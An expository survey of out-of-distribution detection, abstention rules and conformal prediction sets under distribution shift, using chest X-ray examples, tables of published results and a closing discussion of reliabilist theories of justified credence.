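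To test whether larger networks avoid the problem, Li and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures using the networks' features. A real detector would not have the unfamiliar pictures to train on. They call the oracle's shortfall from a perfect AUROC "irreducible error". It was still over 5% for the largest version of DINOv2, a network pretrained on internet-scale data, when the unfamiliar pictures came from ImageNet-OOD, a test set of classes outside the original 1,000. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, since a non-linear oracle might separate some pictures that a linear one cannot.

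Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector may miss it. Li and colleagues repeated the Mahalanobis calculation using only the main directions of variation that best separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures. This raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average, but they needed the unfamiliar pictures to choose the directions. Directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar pictures also made detection worse on other sets. A developer would therefore have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

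Detection scores computed from a classifier's raw scores can mistake familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones, and vice versa. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is uncertain which of several reasonable labels to choose, even though the pictures are familiar. Li and colleagues found that these detection scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

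Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar pictures, the average FPR@95 was over 60% for the MSP, the energy score and two similar scores, but networks differed widely. On ImageNet-OOD, the MSP's FPR@95 was 83% for a small standard network and 56% for the largest DINOv2, so even with DINOv2 the detector accepted more than half of the unfamiliar pictures.

### Attempts to repair the scores

Outlier exposure adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the classifier to be uncertain about them:

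loss = average log loss on training inputs + α × average log loss on outliers.

For outliers, the target gives every class the same probability. The technique resembles adding textures to the calibration set, but it changes the whole network instead of only the temperature, so it can also change the predicted labels.

Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about many kinds of image, on a classifier of small photographs in ten classes. It improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on shifted pictures of the familiar classes, such as blurred ones. A hospital that expects a new scanner might reasonably prefer a classifier that labels the new images correctly to one that flags them all.

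Another approach is to give the classifier an additional class for all unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the additional class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

Bayesian methods and ensembles classify an input as unfamiliar if plausible networks disagree about it. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over a network's parameter values, and an ensemble approximates this distribution with its members. Li and colleagues object that as familiar training data accumulate, fewer parameter values remain plausible, so the disagreement disappears even on unfamiliar inputs. When they trained the last layer of a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks with a Bayesian approximation, adding data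 made detection worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

That experiment is weaker evidence against ensembles than against the Bayesian method it used. Enough data can determine every parameter of a single linear layer, but large networks may make the same predictions on all the training data and still make different ones elsewhere. Ensembles may therefore stop being useful for detection more slowly than the experiment suggests.

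Combining scores did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to the MSP, which helped some networks detect pictures of textures. On other test sets, the sum did not clearly outperform either score alone. Neither score can distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs if they have the same features.

### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model may seem to avoid these objections because it learns what the training inputs look like, including details that are irrelevant to the labels. By Bayes' rule, however, the odds that an input x comes from another population q instead of the training distribution p are

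odds = [q(x) / p(x)] × prior odds.

A generative model of the training data estimates only p(x), the density of an input x under the training distribution. A low p(x) is evidence that x came from another population only if x has a higher density under that population.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with numbers drawn from two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar inputs centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. A generative model centred on 0 matches the familiar inputs exactly, and its density gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the familiar inputs very badly but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the score then ranks larger numbers as less familiar. Which score is best depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie. If they centred on −2 instead, the shifted model's AUROC would be 0.079, while the correct model's would still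 be 0.855.

Density also depends on details that may not matter. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If cats and dogs are equally common, a model that learns the frequency of each breed will give a typical dog a hundredth of the likelihood of a typical cat. These likelihoods describe the breeds accurately but are useless for recognising pictures that show neither animal.

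Experiments show the same conflict. Li and colleagues fitted a bell-curve model to the features of ImageNet pictures, then gradually swapped its estimates of how the features vary for a cruder assumption. The model became steadily worse at describing the familiar pictures but better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. They also tested a diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained on ImageNet. It detected photographs of plants and animals from another collection fairly well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately despite never having trained on them.

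Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled method, not merely a fix for density-based detection, which agrees with the formula above. But computing the ratio requires a stand-in for q, and choosing one again means making an assumption about which inputs will arrive.

### Benchmark results, pretraining and a reply

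Simple scores often work well when the unfamiliar inputs are clearly different from the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the MSP detected pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95 for a classifier of small photographs with 10 classes, and 0.91 for one with 100 classes. Detection was harder when the difference was subtler. For a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but 0.61 on blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers.

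Large-scale pretraining helps because a network that has learned from varied data is more likely to have features that separate new classes from familiar ones. Li and colleagues evaluated 54 networks and found that higher accuracy on ImageNet generally went with better detection. They recommend extensive pretraining over many classes for anyone who uses a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs. However, some of the best results came from networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, so the "unfamiliar" classes were not new to them.

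Benchmarks can also make detectors look worse than they are. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The benchmark labeled memos as unfamiliar, but both the network's training data and the detector's examples of familiar documents included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from both sets and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

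Balachandran presents this work as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. The faulty benchmark could be corrected, whereas the limitation Li and colleagues describe remains on clean data. The rest of Balachandran's paper supports their argument. In 19 corrected settings, a linear classifier given labelled unfamiliar inputs separated them from familiar ones with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, but no detector without such labels matched it.

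Balachandran also devised a test for this kind of contamination and applied it to 24 standard benchmark pairs. The test flagged only one pair, two similar photograph collections, and Balachandran attributes that result to the difficulty of telling them apart rather than to contamination. Such contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the high failure rates in Li and colleagues' experiments.

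### When detection is learnable

The experiments do not show whether a better algorithm could solve the problem. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines what a general solution would be. The algorithm receives only familiar examples, and as their number grows, its error must approach the lowest error that any permitted detector could achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar populations under consideration.

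They proved that no algorithm can do this if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is possible. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look alike. Suppose 10% of familiar films are almost blank, and so are all the unfamiliar ones. The table counts the mistakes among 1,000 films under two rules for almost blank films.

| Unfamiliar films in 1,000 | Mistakes if the detector accepts blank films | Mistakes if it flags them |
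|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 99 |
| 500 | 500 | 50 |

The detector should accept blank films in the first case and flag them in the second. But the training data contain no unfamiliar films, so they are the same in both cases and give the algorithm no basis for choosing.

Removing all overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that a detector can learn to tell them apart, because any finite sample of familiar inputs leaves gaps. An input in a gap could belong to a part of the familiar population that the sample missed or to an unfamiliar class. Fang and colleagues showed that, for detectors built from standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but this helps little in practice because the number of possible images is so large. A greyscale picture 28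 pixels square with 256 levels of brightness has about 10^1888 possible versions.

Detection is easier if a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. A detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as the training sample grows. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) analysed this and several similar cases in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. With a minimum distance, detection always becomes accurate given enough training examples, but they guarantee in advance how many are enough only if the region of familiar inputs has a known maximum extent.

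Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. They also strengthen one of the negative results, showing that when there is no overlap and nothing else is assumed, detection can remain unlearnable even with no limit on the number of examples or the choice of detector.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory from error rates to the AUROC and again concluded that no detector will work in every setting. Images that clearly differ from the training data satisfy the conditions favourable to detection, but a collapsed lung on an otherwise ordinary chest X-ray may not. As with corrections for distribution shift, a guarantee requires an assumption about the inputs the classifier will receive.

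### Unfamiliar inputs and unwarranted predictions

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would not establish which predictions to trust. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between inputs outside the training distribution and inputs the classifier gets wrong. When an input belongs to a class that was not in the training data, it is always both. In other cases, the classifier can be right on an input outside the training distribution or wrong on one inside it.

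A classifier can be right about an input unlike its training data. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of test photographs, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged every brightened photograph would have rejected four correct predictions for each error. If someone had tested the classifier on labelled photographs of this kind, a confidence of 0.8 in such predictions could be warranted.

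One failure that Li and colleagues report may be of this kind. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, then gave it sentence pairs based on image captions. The detectors accepted about 95% of these pairs, the rate expected if they looked entirely familiar. Accepting a pair misidentifies its source, but the model may still be able to classify it, since the same three labels apply to captions.

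A prediction can also be unwarranted when the input is familiar. Label shift and concept shift can make the classifier's old confidence wrong for films that look exactly like the training films, so a detector that examines films one at a time cannot pick up either change. Classifiers also misclassify some familiar inputs even without these shifts. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector in 18 tests with new classes. In most of the tests, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and all the missed errors were on familiar images.

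They therefore recommend judging detectors by the errors they catch. The choice of measure affects which detector looks best. One detector draws boxes around the features of the training examples and flags everything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors in their comparison, but was not clearly better than the others when they scored it on recognising unfamiliar inputs. Drawing the boxes only around correctly classified training examples raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

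Uncertainty between labels, which the MSP measures, is a reasonable sign of a likely mistake but a poor sign that an input comes from a new population. On familiar test data, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one 97% of the time for handwritten digits, 93% for photographs in ten classes and 87% for photographs in a hundred. Distribution shift weakens this ability to separate correct predictions from wrong ones too, as Su and colleagues found for new types of familiar classes.

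## Abstaining, and answering with a set of labels

A classifier that might mislabel an X-ray can abstain and leave it to a radiologist, or it can answer with a set of labels that probably includes the right one. Both approaches come with guarantees about how often the answers are right, but those guarantees can fail when the patient population changes.

### When to abstain

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and sending a film to a radiologist costs c. If the predicted label is right with probability s, answering has an expected cost of 1 − s, so abstaining is cheaper when 1 − s is greater than c. This gives Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970:

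answer only if the largest class probability exceeds 1 − c.

With an abstention cost of c = 0.25, the classifier answers when its highest class probability is above 0.75. The cost can also vary between inputs, for example if some films take a radiologist longer to read. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for such variation. The rule does not need exact probabilities, only which side of the threshold the true probability is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

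An error in an estimated probability matters when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier findings that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. In the example of sharp and blurred films, accuracy at confidence 0.8 fell to 68% at the second hospital. Answering one of these films there therefore has an expected loss of 0.32 instead of 0.20, so referring it to a radiologist would have a lower expected loss.

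Many developers limit the error rate among answered cases instead of setting a cost. Lowering the threshold lets the classifier answer more cases, usually at a higher error rate, and the risk–coverage curve plots this trade-off. (Here "coverage" means the share of cases answered. Below, it refers only to prediction sets.) In the first worked example of the ECE, which has a hundred predictions, the classifier answers 60 films and gets 15% of them wrong if it answers only at confidence 0.9. If it answers all the films, it gets 23% wrong.

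Since 77 of the 100 predictions are right, a classifier whose confidences ranked every right prediction above every wrong one could answer for 77 films without error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, studied the gap between real classifiers and this ideal. Recalibration that keeps the order of the confidences cannot narrow the gap, because the same films still come first. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes, but in tests on photographs in 100 classes it improved the ECE and left the gap almost unchanged. Ensembles narrowed the gap most, because averaging several networks reorders the predictions. The gap was wider on more severely corrupted test photographs and on tissue slides from a new hospital.

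### Thresholds after a shift

A classifier can exceed an error limit even if it stays calibrated. Suppose it answers films at two confidence levels, 0.99 and 0.8, and is calibrated at both. If 90% of the answered films are at the higher level, the error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 3%. At a hospital where the two levels are equally common, the error rate is 10.5%, which would break a developer's promise to keep it below 5%. Chow's rule still gives the right decision for each film, because it compares expected losses one film at a time.

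Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early test of abstention under shift in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, a language model, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on an equal mixture of these and unfamiliar questions from another source, such as news or trivia. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right on about 80% of the familiar questions and 45% of the unfamiliar ones, so using one threshold for both meant answering too many unfamiliar questions. Refusing all the unfamiliar questions would have been too cautious, because the model answered 40% to 50% of them correctly in most of the unfamiliar data sets.

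Kamath and colleagues then trained a second model to predict whether each answer was right, using the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training data included questions from a third source, which stood in for the unknown one. At 80% accuracy, the system could answer 56% of the questions, compared with 48% using BERT's own confidence and 75% with a perfect ordering. These figures use the best threshold for the test questions, so they measure how well each method orders the questions, not whether a threshold chosen in advance keeps its error rate.

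In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested thresholds chosen in advance. The simplest method picks the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate on the calibration data within the limit. A certified method instead accepts a threshold only if an upper confidence bound on its error rate is within the limit. With 200 calibration cases, a 10% limit and 90% confidence, even a threshold with no observed errors passes only if it accepts at least 73 cases.

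In one simulation, Zhou and Wang used data from six groups that differed in error rate and in how well the scores revealed errors. They either mixed all six groups in both the calibration and test data or calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The table gives results for a certified method with a 10% limit, which the method is designed to exceed in at most 10% of trials.

| | Same groups | New groups | New groups, strictest threshold |
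|---|---|---|---|
| Trials over the limit | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Cases answered | 64% | 62% | 2% |

The last column shows the results of setting a separate threshold for each calibration group and applying the strictest one to everybody. This eliminated almost all the violations, but also almost all the answers. The simple method exceeded the limit in 49% of trials even without new groups, so sampling error alone can make it fail.

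A few hard groups caused most of the violations. In a test on detecting AI-generated images, Zhou and Wang held out some image generators from calibration. With a 20% limit, the certified threshold never failed when the test data included at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three.

In driving, a threshold can fail when the weather or distance changes. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a system that detects cars in laser scans of the road. They set thresholds to limit the average share of wrong detections among those accepted in each scan. When they treated every scan as an independent case, some thresholds set for short distances or clear weather let the share of wrong detections exceed the limit at long distances or in rain. But scans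 from one drive are not independent, and when they counted whole recordings instead, they had too few cases to show that any threshold met its limit. No failure was statistically clear either. In rain, the AUROC for separating correct detections from wrong ones did not fall, so a stable AUROC is no evidence that an old threshold still works.

Other thresholds have still worked on new data. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds for language models' factual claims on one benchmark and applied them to another, where error rates stayed broadly near their targets. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) used thresholds to decide when a reasoning model should stop working on a problem. On a new data set, uncorrected thresholds led to far too many errors, while thresholds based on an upper confidence bound kept errors within the limit. The margin that such a bound adds for sampling error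 can also absorb some shift, but the calibration data don't indicate how much shift to expect.

In theory, abstention can protect against any shift if the classifier is allowed to abstain often enough. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assumptions about the shift or permission to abstain on some inputs. In Ben-David and colleagues' example of alternating points on a line, a classifier that abstained on all six new points would make no errors but would be useless on the new population.

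### Support from similar training examples

A certified threshold is based on an average over many cases. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, wanted evidence for each prediction. They started from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, which Edmund Gettier famously disputed. In their "epistemic classifiers", the predicted label is the belief. Nobody can check whether the label is true when the prediction is made, so they require only that it be justified.

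The justification comes from labelled training examples that resemble the input. In one version, the method looks at one or more layers of the network, which can include the input itself, and collects the labels of all training examples within a fixed distance. If every chosen layer has at least one such neighbour, the method combines their labels into one set. It then attaches one of three verdicts to the prediction:

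- "I know", if the set contains only the predicted label.
- "I may know", if it contains the predicted label and others.
- "I don't know", if it lacks the predicted label or some layer has no neighbours.

For example, a film labelled as pneumonia gets "I may know" if its neighbours are all pneumonia films in a late layer but include healthy films in an early one. The verdicts depend heavily on the distance within which films count as neighbours, because a tiny distance leaves every film without neighbours and a huge one gives every film neighbours from all classes. Virani and colleagues chose the distance that gave the most "I know" verdicts on validation data.

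The baseline for this method is an ordinary confidence threshold, tuned to answer a similar share of clean cases. In the table, only "I know" verdicts count as answers. The adversarial images contain small changes designed to mislead the network. The power-grid task is to predict whether an electricity grid is stable.

| Test data | Threshold: answered | Threshold: accuracy | Neighbours: answered | Neighbours: accuracy |
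|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clean | 62% | 99.8% | 59% | 99.7% |
| Digits, adversarial | 85% | 2.6% | 0% | – |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | 63% | 6.4% | 14% | 1.5% |
| Power grid, clean | 66% | 99.5% | 62% | 99.2% |
| Power grid, noisy | 77% | 72% | 33% | 74% |

The neighbour method abstained on most of the badly corrupted inputs that the confidence threshold accepted. But on the noisy power-grid data, the accuracy of its "I know" verdicts fell from 99% to 74%, hardly better than the confidence threshold's, even though the method answered fewer than half as many cases. On adversarial traffic signs, nearly all of its remaining "I know" verdicts were wrong.

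When applied to a single layer, the method is close to an OOD score. It rejects an input that is too far from the training data, and also checks that the neighbours' labels agree. The check is useful because it distinguishes doubt due to conflicting examples from doubt due to a lack of examples. A doctor could also look at the examples, but they justify the label only if inputs that are close together in that layer usually share a label, and the evidence for this comes from the old population.

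That evidence can mislead. In the network that gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, a dog could have only cats as neighbours and be classified as "cat" with the verdict "I know". After a change in diagnostic criteria, a film's neighbours would still have their old labels. Virani and colleagues regard the mismatch between distance and meaning as their most important unsolved problem. *Variational Encoder-based Reliable Classification* (2020) warns that distances in early layers can lead to an "ill-informed justification" and measures distance in a separately learned representation instead. A better measure of similarity would strengthen the evidence, but it would still need testing on the new population.

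### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives a set of labels and controls how often the set contains the true one. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes the split version for predicting numbers. For a classifier, the split version works as follows.

1. Train the classifier, and set aside n labelled calibration cases that played no part in the training.
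2. Give each calibration case a score that is high when its true label fits badly, such as 1 minus the probability the classifier gives that label.
3. For a target coverage of 1 − α, find the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), counting from the smallest and rounding up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new input, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration films and a target of 90%, the rank is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A film with probabilities of 0.8 for pneumonia and 0.2 for healthy gets the set {pneumonia}, and one with 0.6 and 0.4 gets {pneumonia, healthy}.

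The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to come in any order. Random draws from one population satisfy this. The score of the new film's true label is then equally likely to have any rank among the hundred scores. It is at or below the threshold if its rank is 90 or lower, and the probability of that is exactly 90% when there are no ties. The classifier does not have to be calibrated or even accurate, although a poor one tends to produce larger sets.

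The 90% is an average over both possible calibration sets and new films. For a particular set of 99 calibration films, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

### Sets for a new mix of inputs

After a shift, the new film is no longer exchangeable with the calibration films. Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to covariate shift by weighting each calibration score by its film's importance weight. The total also includes the new film's weight, and the method gives that film an infinite score because its true label is unknown. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total.

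The threshold can be infinite if a new film is of a kind that is rare in the calibration data. Suppose the 99 calibration weights add up to 99 and the new film has a weight of 20. The calibration films then carry only 99/119, or 83%, of the total weight. No finite threshold reaches the required 90% of the weight, so the set contains every label. This protects coverage but gives the doctor no information about the film.

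Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections, where the prediction is a range of values instead of a set of labels. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% after an artificial covariate shift. Weighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated from unlabelled inputs. Coverage varied more between trials than it had without the shift, because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

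These inputs had only five measurements, so the weights were relatively easy to estimate. Estimating them for images is much harder. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) emphasises that coverage is correct only if covariate shift holds and the weights are exact or close to it.

### Sets for a stream of cases

If the true label becomes known after each prediction, a simpler correction is possible. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted miss rate after every case:

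new α = current α + γ × (target miss rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. A success raises α by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel out one miss.

The method needs no assumption about how the data change. If α starts at 0.1, Gibbs and Candès' bound on the difference between the average miss rate and 10% after T cases is

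(0.9 + 0.005) / (0.005 × T) = 181 / T.

After 1,000 cases, this is 18 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak. After 10,000, it is 1.8 points.

In a test on stock-market volatility, a method with a fixed α had a drop in coverage for Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method kept coverage close to 90% over two-year windows. Gibbs and Candès show four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, but report that the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

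The long-run guarantee does not require informative sets. The set contains every label when α falls below zero and is empty when α rises above one. A program could therefore achieve 90% coverage by returning every label nine times out of ten and no labels otherwise. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods. It drops several unrealistic assumptions behind a similar bound for the original method, such as knowing the size of the shift in advance. A hospital could use such methods only if it confirmed its diagnoses quickly, because each update uses the true label.

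### Coverage within each class

Overall coverage can be on target while coverage for one class is far below it. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, sets that cover 92% of the healthy patients and only 52% of those with pneumonia have an overall coverage of 90%. One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each class.

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of threshold on new populations, using labels only from the old population and a target coverage of 90%.

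| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage, shared threshold | Weakest class, shared threshold | Weakest class, separate thresholds | Average set size, shared and separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions performed by new people | 60 | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.9 and 4.7 |
| Corrupted photographs | 100 | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.6 and 3.6 |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.6 and 3.3 |
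| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.9 and 13.9 |

In the last two rows, overall coverage is well above the target while the weakest class is far below it. The clip-art failure is mostly confined to one class, since the weakest tenth of classes averaged 81.5%. Separate thresholds raised the weakest class's coverage in all four tests, but never to 90%. For sketches, they lowered average coverage among the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%.

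More unlabelled inputs cannot solve this problem in general. The right threshold for pneumonia depends on the scores of the new films that really show pneumonia, and those films cannot be reliably identified without labels. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 new films, of which 50 clearly show pneumonia and 200 have an unfamiliar shadow. Those 200 may all show pneumonia or all be healthy. If they all show pneumonia, there are 250 cases, and 90% coverage allows at most 25 misses, so at least 175 of the 200 label sets must include pneumonia. If the 200 films are healthy, those 175 pneumonia labels are unnecessary. Han and colleagues prove that any method without new labels will include unnecessary labels in this way if it has to cover every class under both possibilities.

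The old separate thresholds remain valid if the hospital can assume label shift, and importance weights can correct them if it can assume covariate shift. Otherwise, the hospital needs new diagnoses.

Han and colleagues also calculate how many labels their method needs. It guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that every class reaches its target coverage. With 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, it needs at least 74 labels per class before all the thresholds are finite. With two classes, it needs at least 42 per class. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a hospital would have to confirm about 840 diagnoses to find 42 cases. Precise thresholds need more labels, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many.

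The guarantee also makes the sets larger. With 79 labels per class in the test on actions, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary conformal thresholds fitted to the same new labels. The ordinary thresholds gave no joint guarantee for all the classes. With only 19 labels per class, they covered the weakest classes less well than thresholds from the old data, and they needed about 42 labels per class to do better.

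### A guarantee and a single patient

A 90% guarantee helps a hospital plan because it limits how often the sets will miss the right diagnosis across its patients. For one patient, the probability can be different. Suppose there are only two possible labels, 40% of the sets contain both, and none are empty. The sets with both labels are always right, so for overall coverage of 90%, the sets with one label need to be right only 50 times in 60, or 83% of the time. If a patient's set is {pneumonia}, the chance that it is correct may therefore not be 90%.

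Coverage of 90% overall could consist of 98% on sharp films and 82% on blurred ones, if the two are equally common. A doctor who can see that a film is blurred has good reason to use the 82% instead of the 90%, provided someone has measured it on comparable patients. Separate thresholds for sharp and blurred films would fix this difference but not differences within each group, and the groups cannot be subdivided all the way down to single films. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, when predicting a number from continuous inputs, a method that guarantees coverage at almost every individual input for any population must give ranges of infinite average length.

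## When a degree of confidence is justified

A doctor reading a blurred film can rely on the 90% coverage measured over all films or the 82% measured over blurred ones. Preferring the 82% figure assumes some view of what makes a degree of confidence justified. Philosophers have developed such views mainly for human beliefs, but one family of them, reliabilism, is easy to apply to classifiers because it evaluates a belief by the process that produced it.

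### From beliefs to degrees of belief

In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Goldman argued that earlier theories of justification failed because they ignored what causes a belief. In one example, a man believes a complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. His belief could not be false, but it is not justified. Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that caused it is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning usually meet this standard, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the theory is vague about what share of the beliefs must be true, though the share can be less than 100% and must be well above half.

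Goldman did not assume that people with justified beliefs know that their beliefs are justified or can defend them. His theory can therefore apply to a program that cannot explain its outputs. Some critics find this too permissive. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such powers exist. Norman comes to believe, through clairvoyance, that the president is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, but BonJour considers it unjustified.

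Goldman's definition does not fit degrees of belief, or credences, because a credence of 0.7 in rain is neither true nor false, even though the claim that it will rain is one or the other. Tang (2016), in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, considers repairing the definition by counting how often the claims are true. Suppose it rains on 90% of days in a city. A resident who knows this has a credence of 0.51 in rain each day for a month, and it happens to rain every day that month. Every claim is true, but a credence of 0.51 is far too low to be justified.

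Another repair would require most credences to match objective chances. Tang's counterexample is Jack, who knowingly makes true statements 60% of the time and false ones otherwise. A listener who knows only this is justified in having a credence of 0.6 in each statement, even if the facts are already settled, so that its chance of being true is 1 or 0. Diagnosis is similar, since the patient already either has pneumonia or does not.

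### Ramsey's habits

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed another standard in 1926. One of his examples is the habit of inferring that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. According to Ramsey, the best degree of belief for this habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. People can then praise or blame an opinion by asking whether the habit behind it is calibrated. Tang (2025), in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*, stresses that the degree of belief has to match the actual proportion, whether or not anyone knows what it is.

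Ramsey's reason was that credences guide action. He held that a credence of m/n leads to the action that would be best if the situation occurred n times and the claim was true in m of them. For example, a hospital that trusts a confidence of 0.8 when only 68% of such labels are right may accept labels for films it should refer to a radiologist. Matching the true frequency leads to better choices in the long run, though it does not guarantee a good result in any one case.

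### Calibration or closeness to the truth

Dunn defends Ramsey's standard, calibration, against the rival standard of closeness to the truth. If all-or-nothing beliefs are treated as credences of 1, a process that produces mostly truths is both close to the truth on average and nearly calibrated. When beliefs come in degrees, a process can have one of these properties without the other. Dunn illustrates this with three ways of identifying birds from a patch of colour in a tree.

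| Process | Credence | How often true | Brier score | Squared calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue patch, so a blue jay | 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Red patch, so a cardinal | 0.70 | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Blue patch, so a blue jay (too cautious) | 0.60 | 95% | 0.17 | 0.1225 |

By the Brier score, the cautious blue jay process is more reliable than the cardinal process. If reliability determines justification, the cautious process's credences are also better justified, which Dunn considers absurd. Red patches are weaker evidence than blue ones because berries are also red, and a credence of 0.7 is the best response to a red patch. The cautious process has the stronger evidence of a blue patch but responds to it badly.

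Dunn argues that people with weak evidence can still have justified credences, because a person who cannot be right more often can lower the credence to match. All-or-nothing beliefs do not allow this adjustment, and in Goldman's theory people with weak evidence have few justified beliefs. The adjustment improves the Brier score too little. A process that always gives 0.6 and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24, which is worse than the 0.09 of a process that always gives 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. If the Brier score measured justification, moderate credences could never be as well justified as high ones. Other proper scores have the same bias, because they all reward higher credence in a true claim.

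Dunn equates reliability with the calibration term of the Brier score and treats refinement as a separate virtue. On this view, a perfectly reliable process can produce a credence of 0.6.

### Cases that did not happen

A good match in the past can be luck. Dunn imagines a professor who each day lies to the first student who asks a question, tells the truth to the second, and keeps alternating. Jane often asks questions and has always happened to be an even-numbered student, so all her resulting beliefs are true. But her method is unreliable, because she could easily have arrived one place earlier or later.

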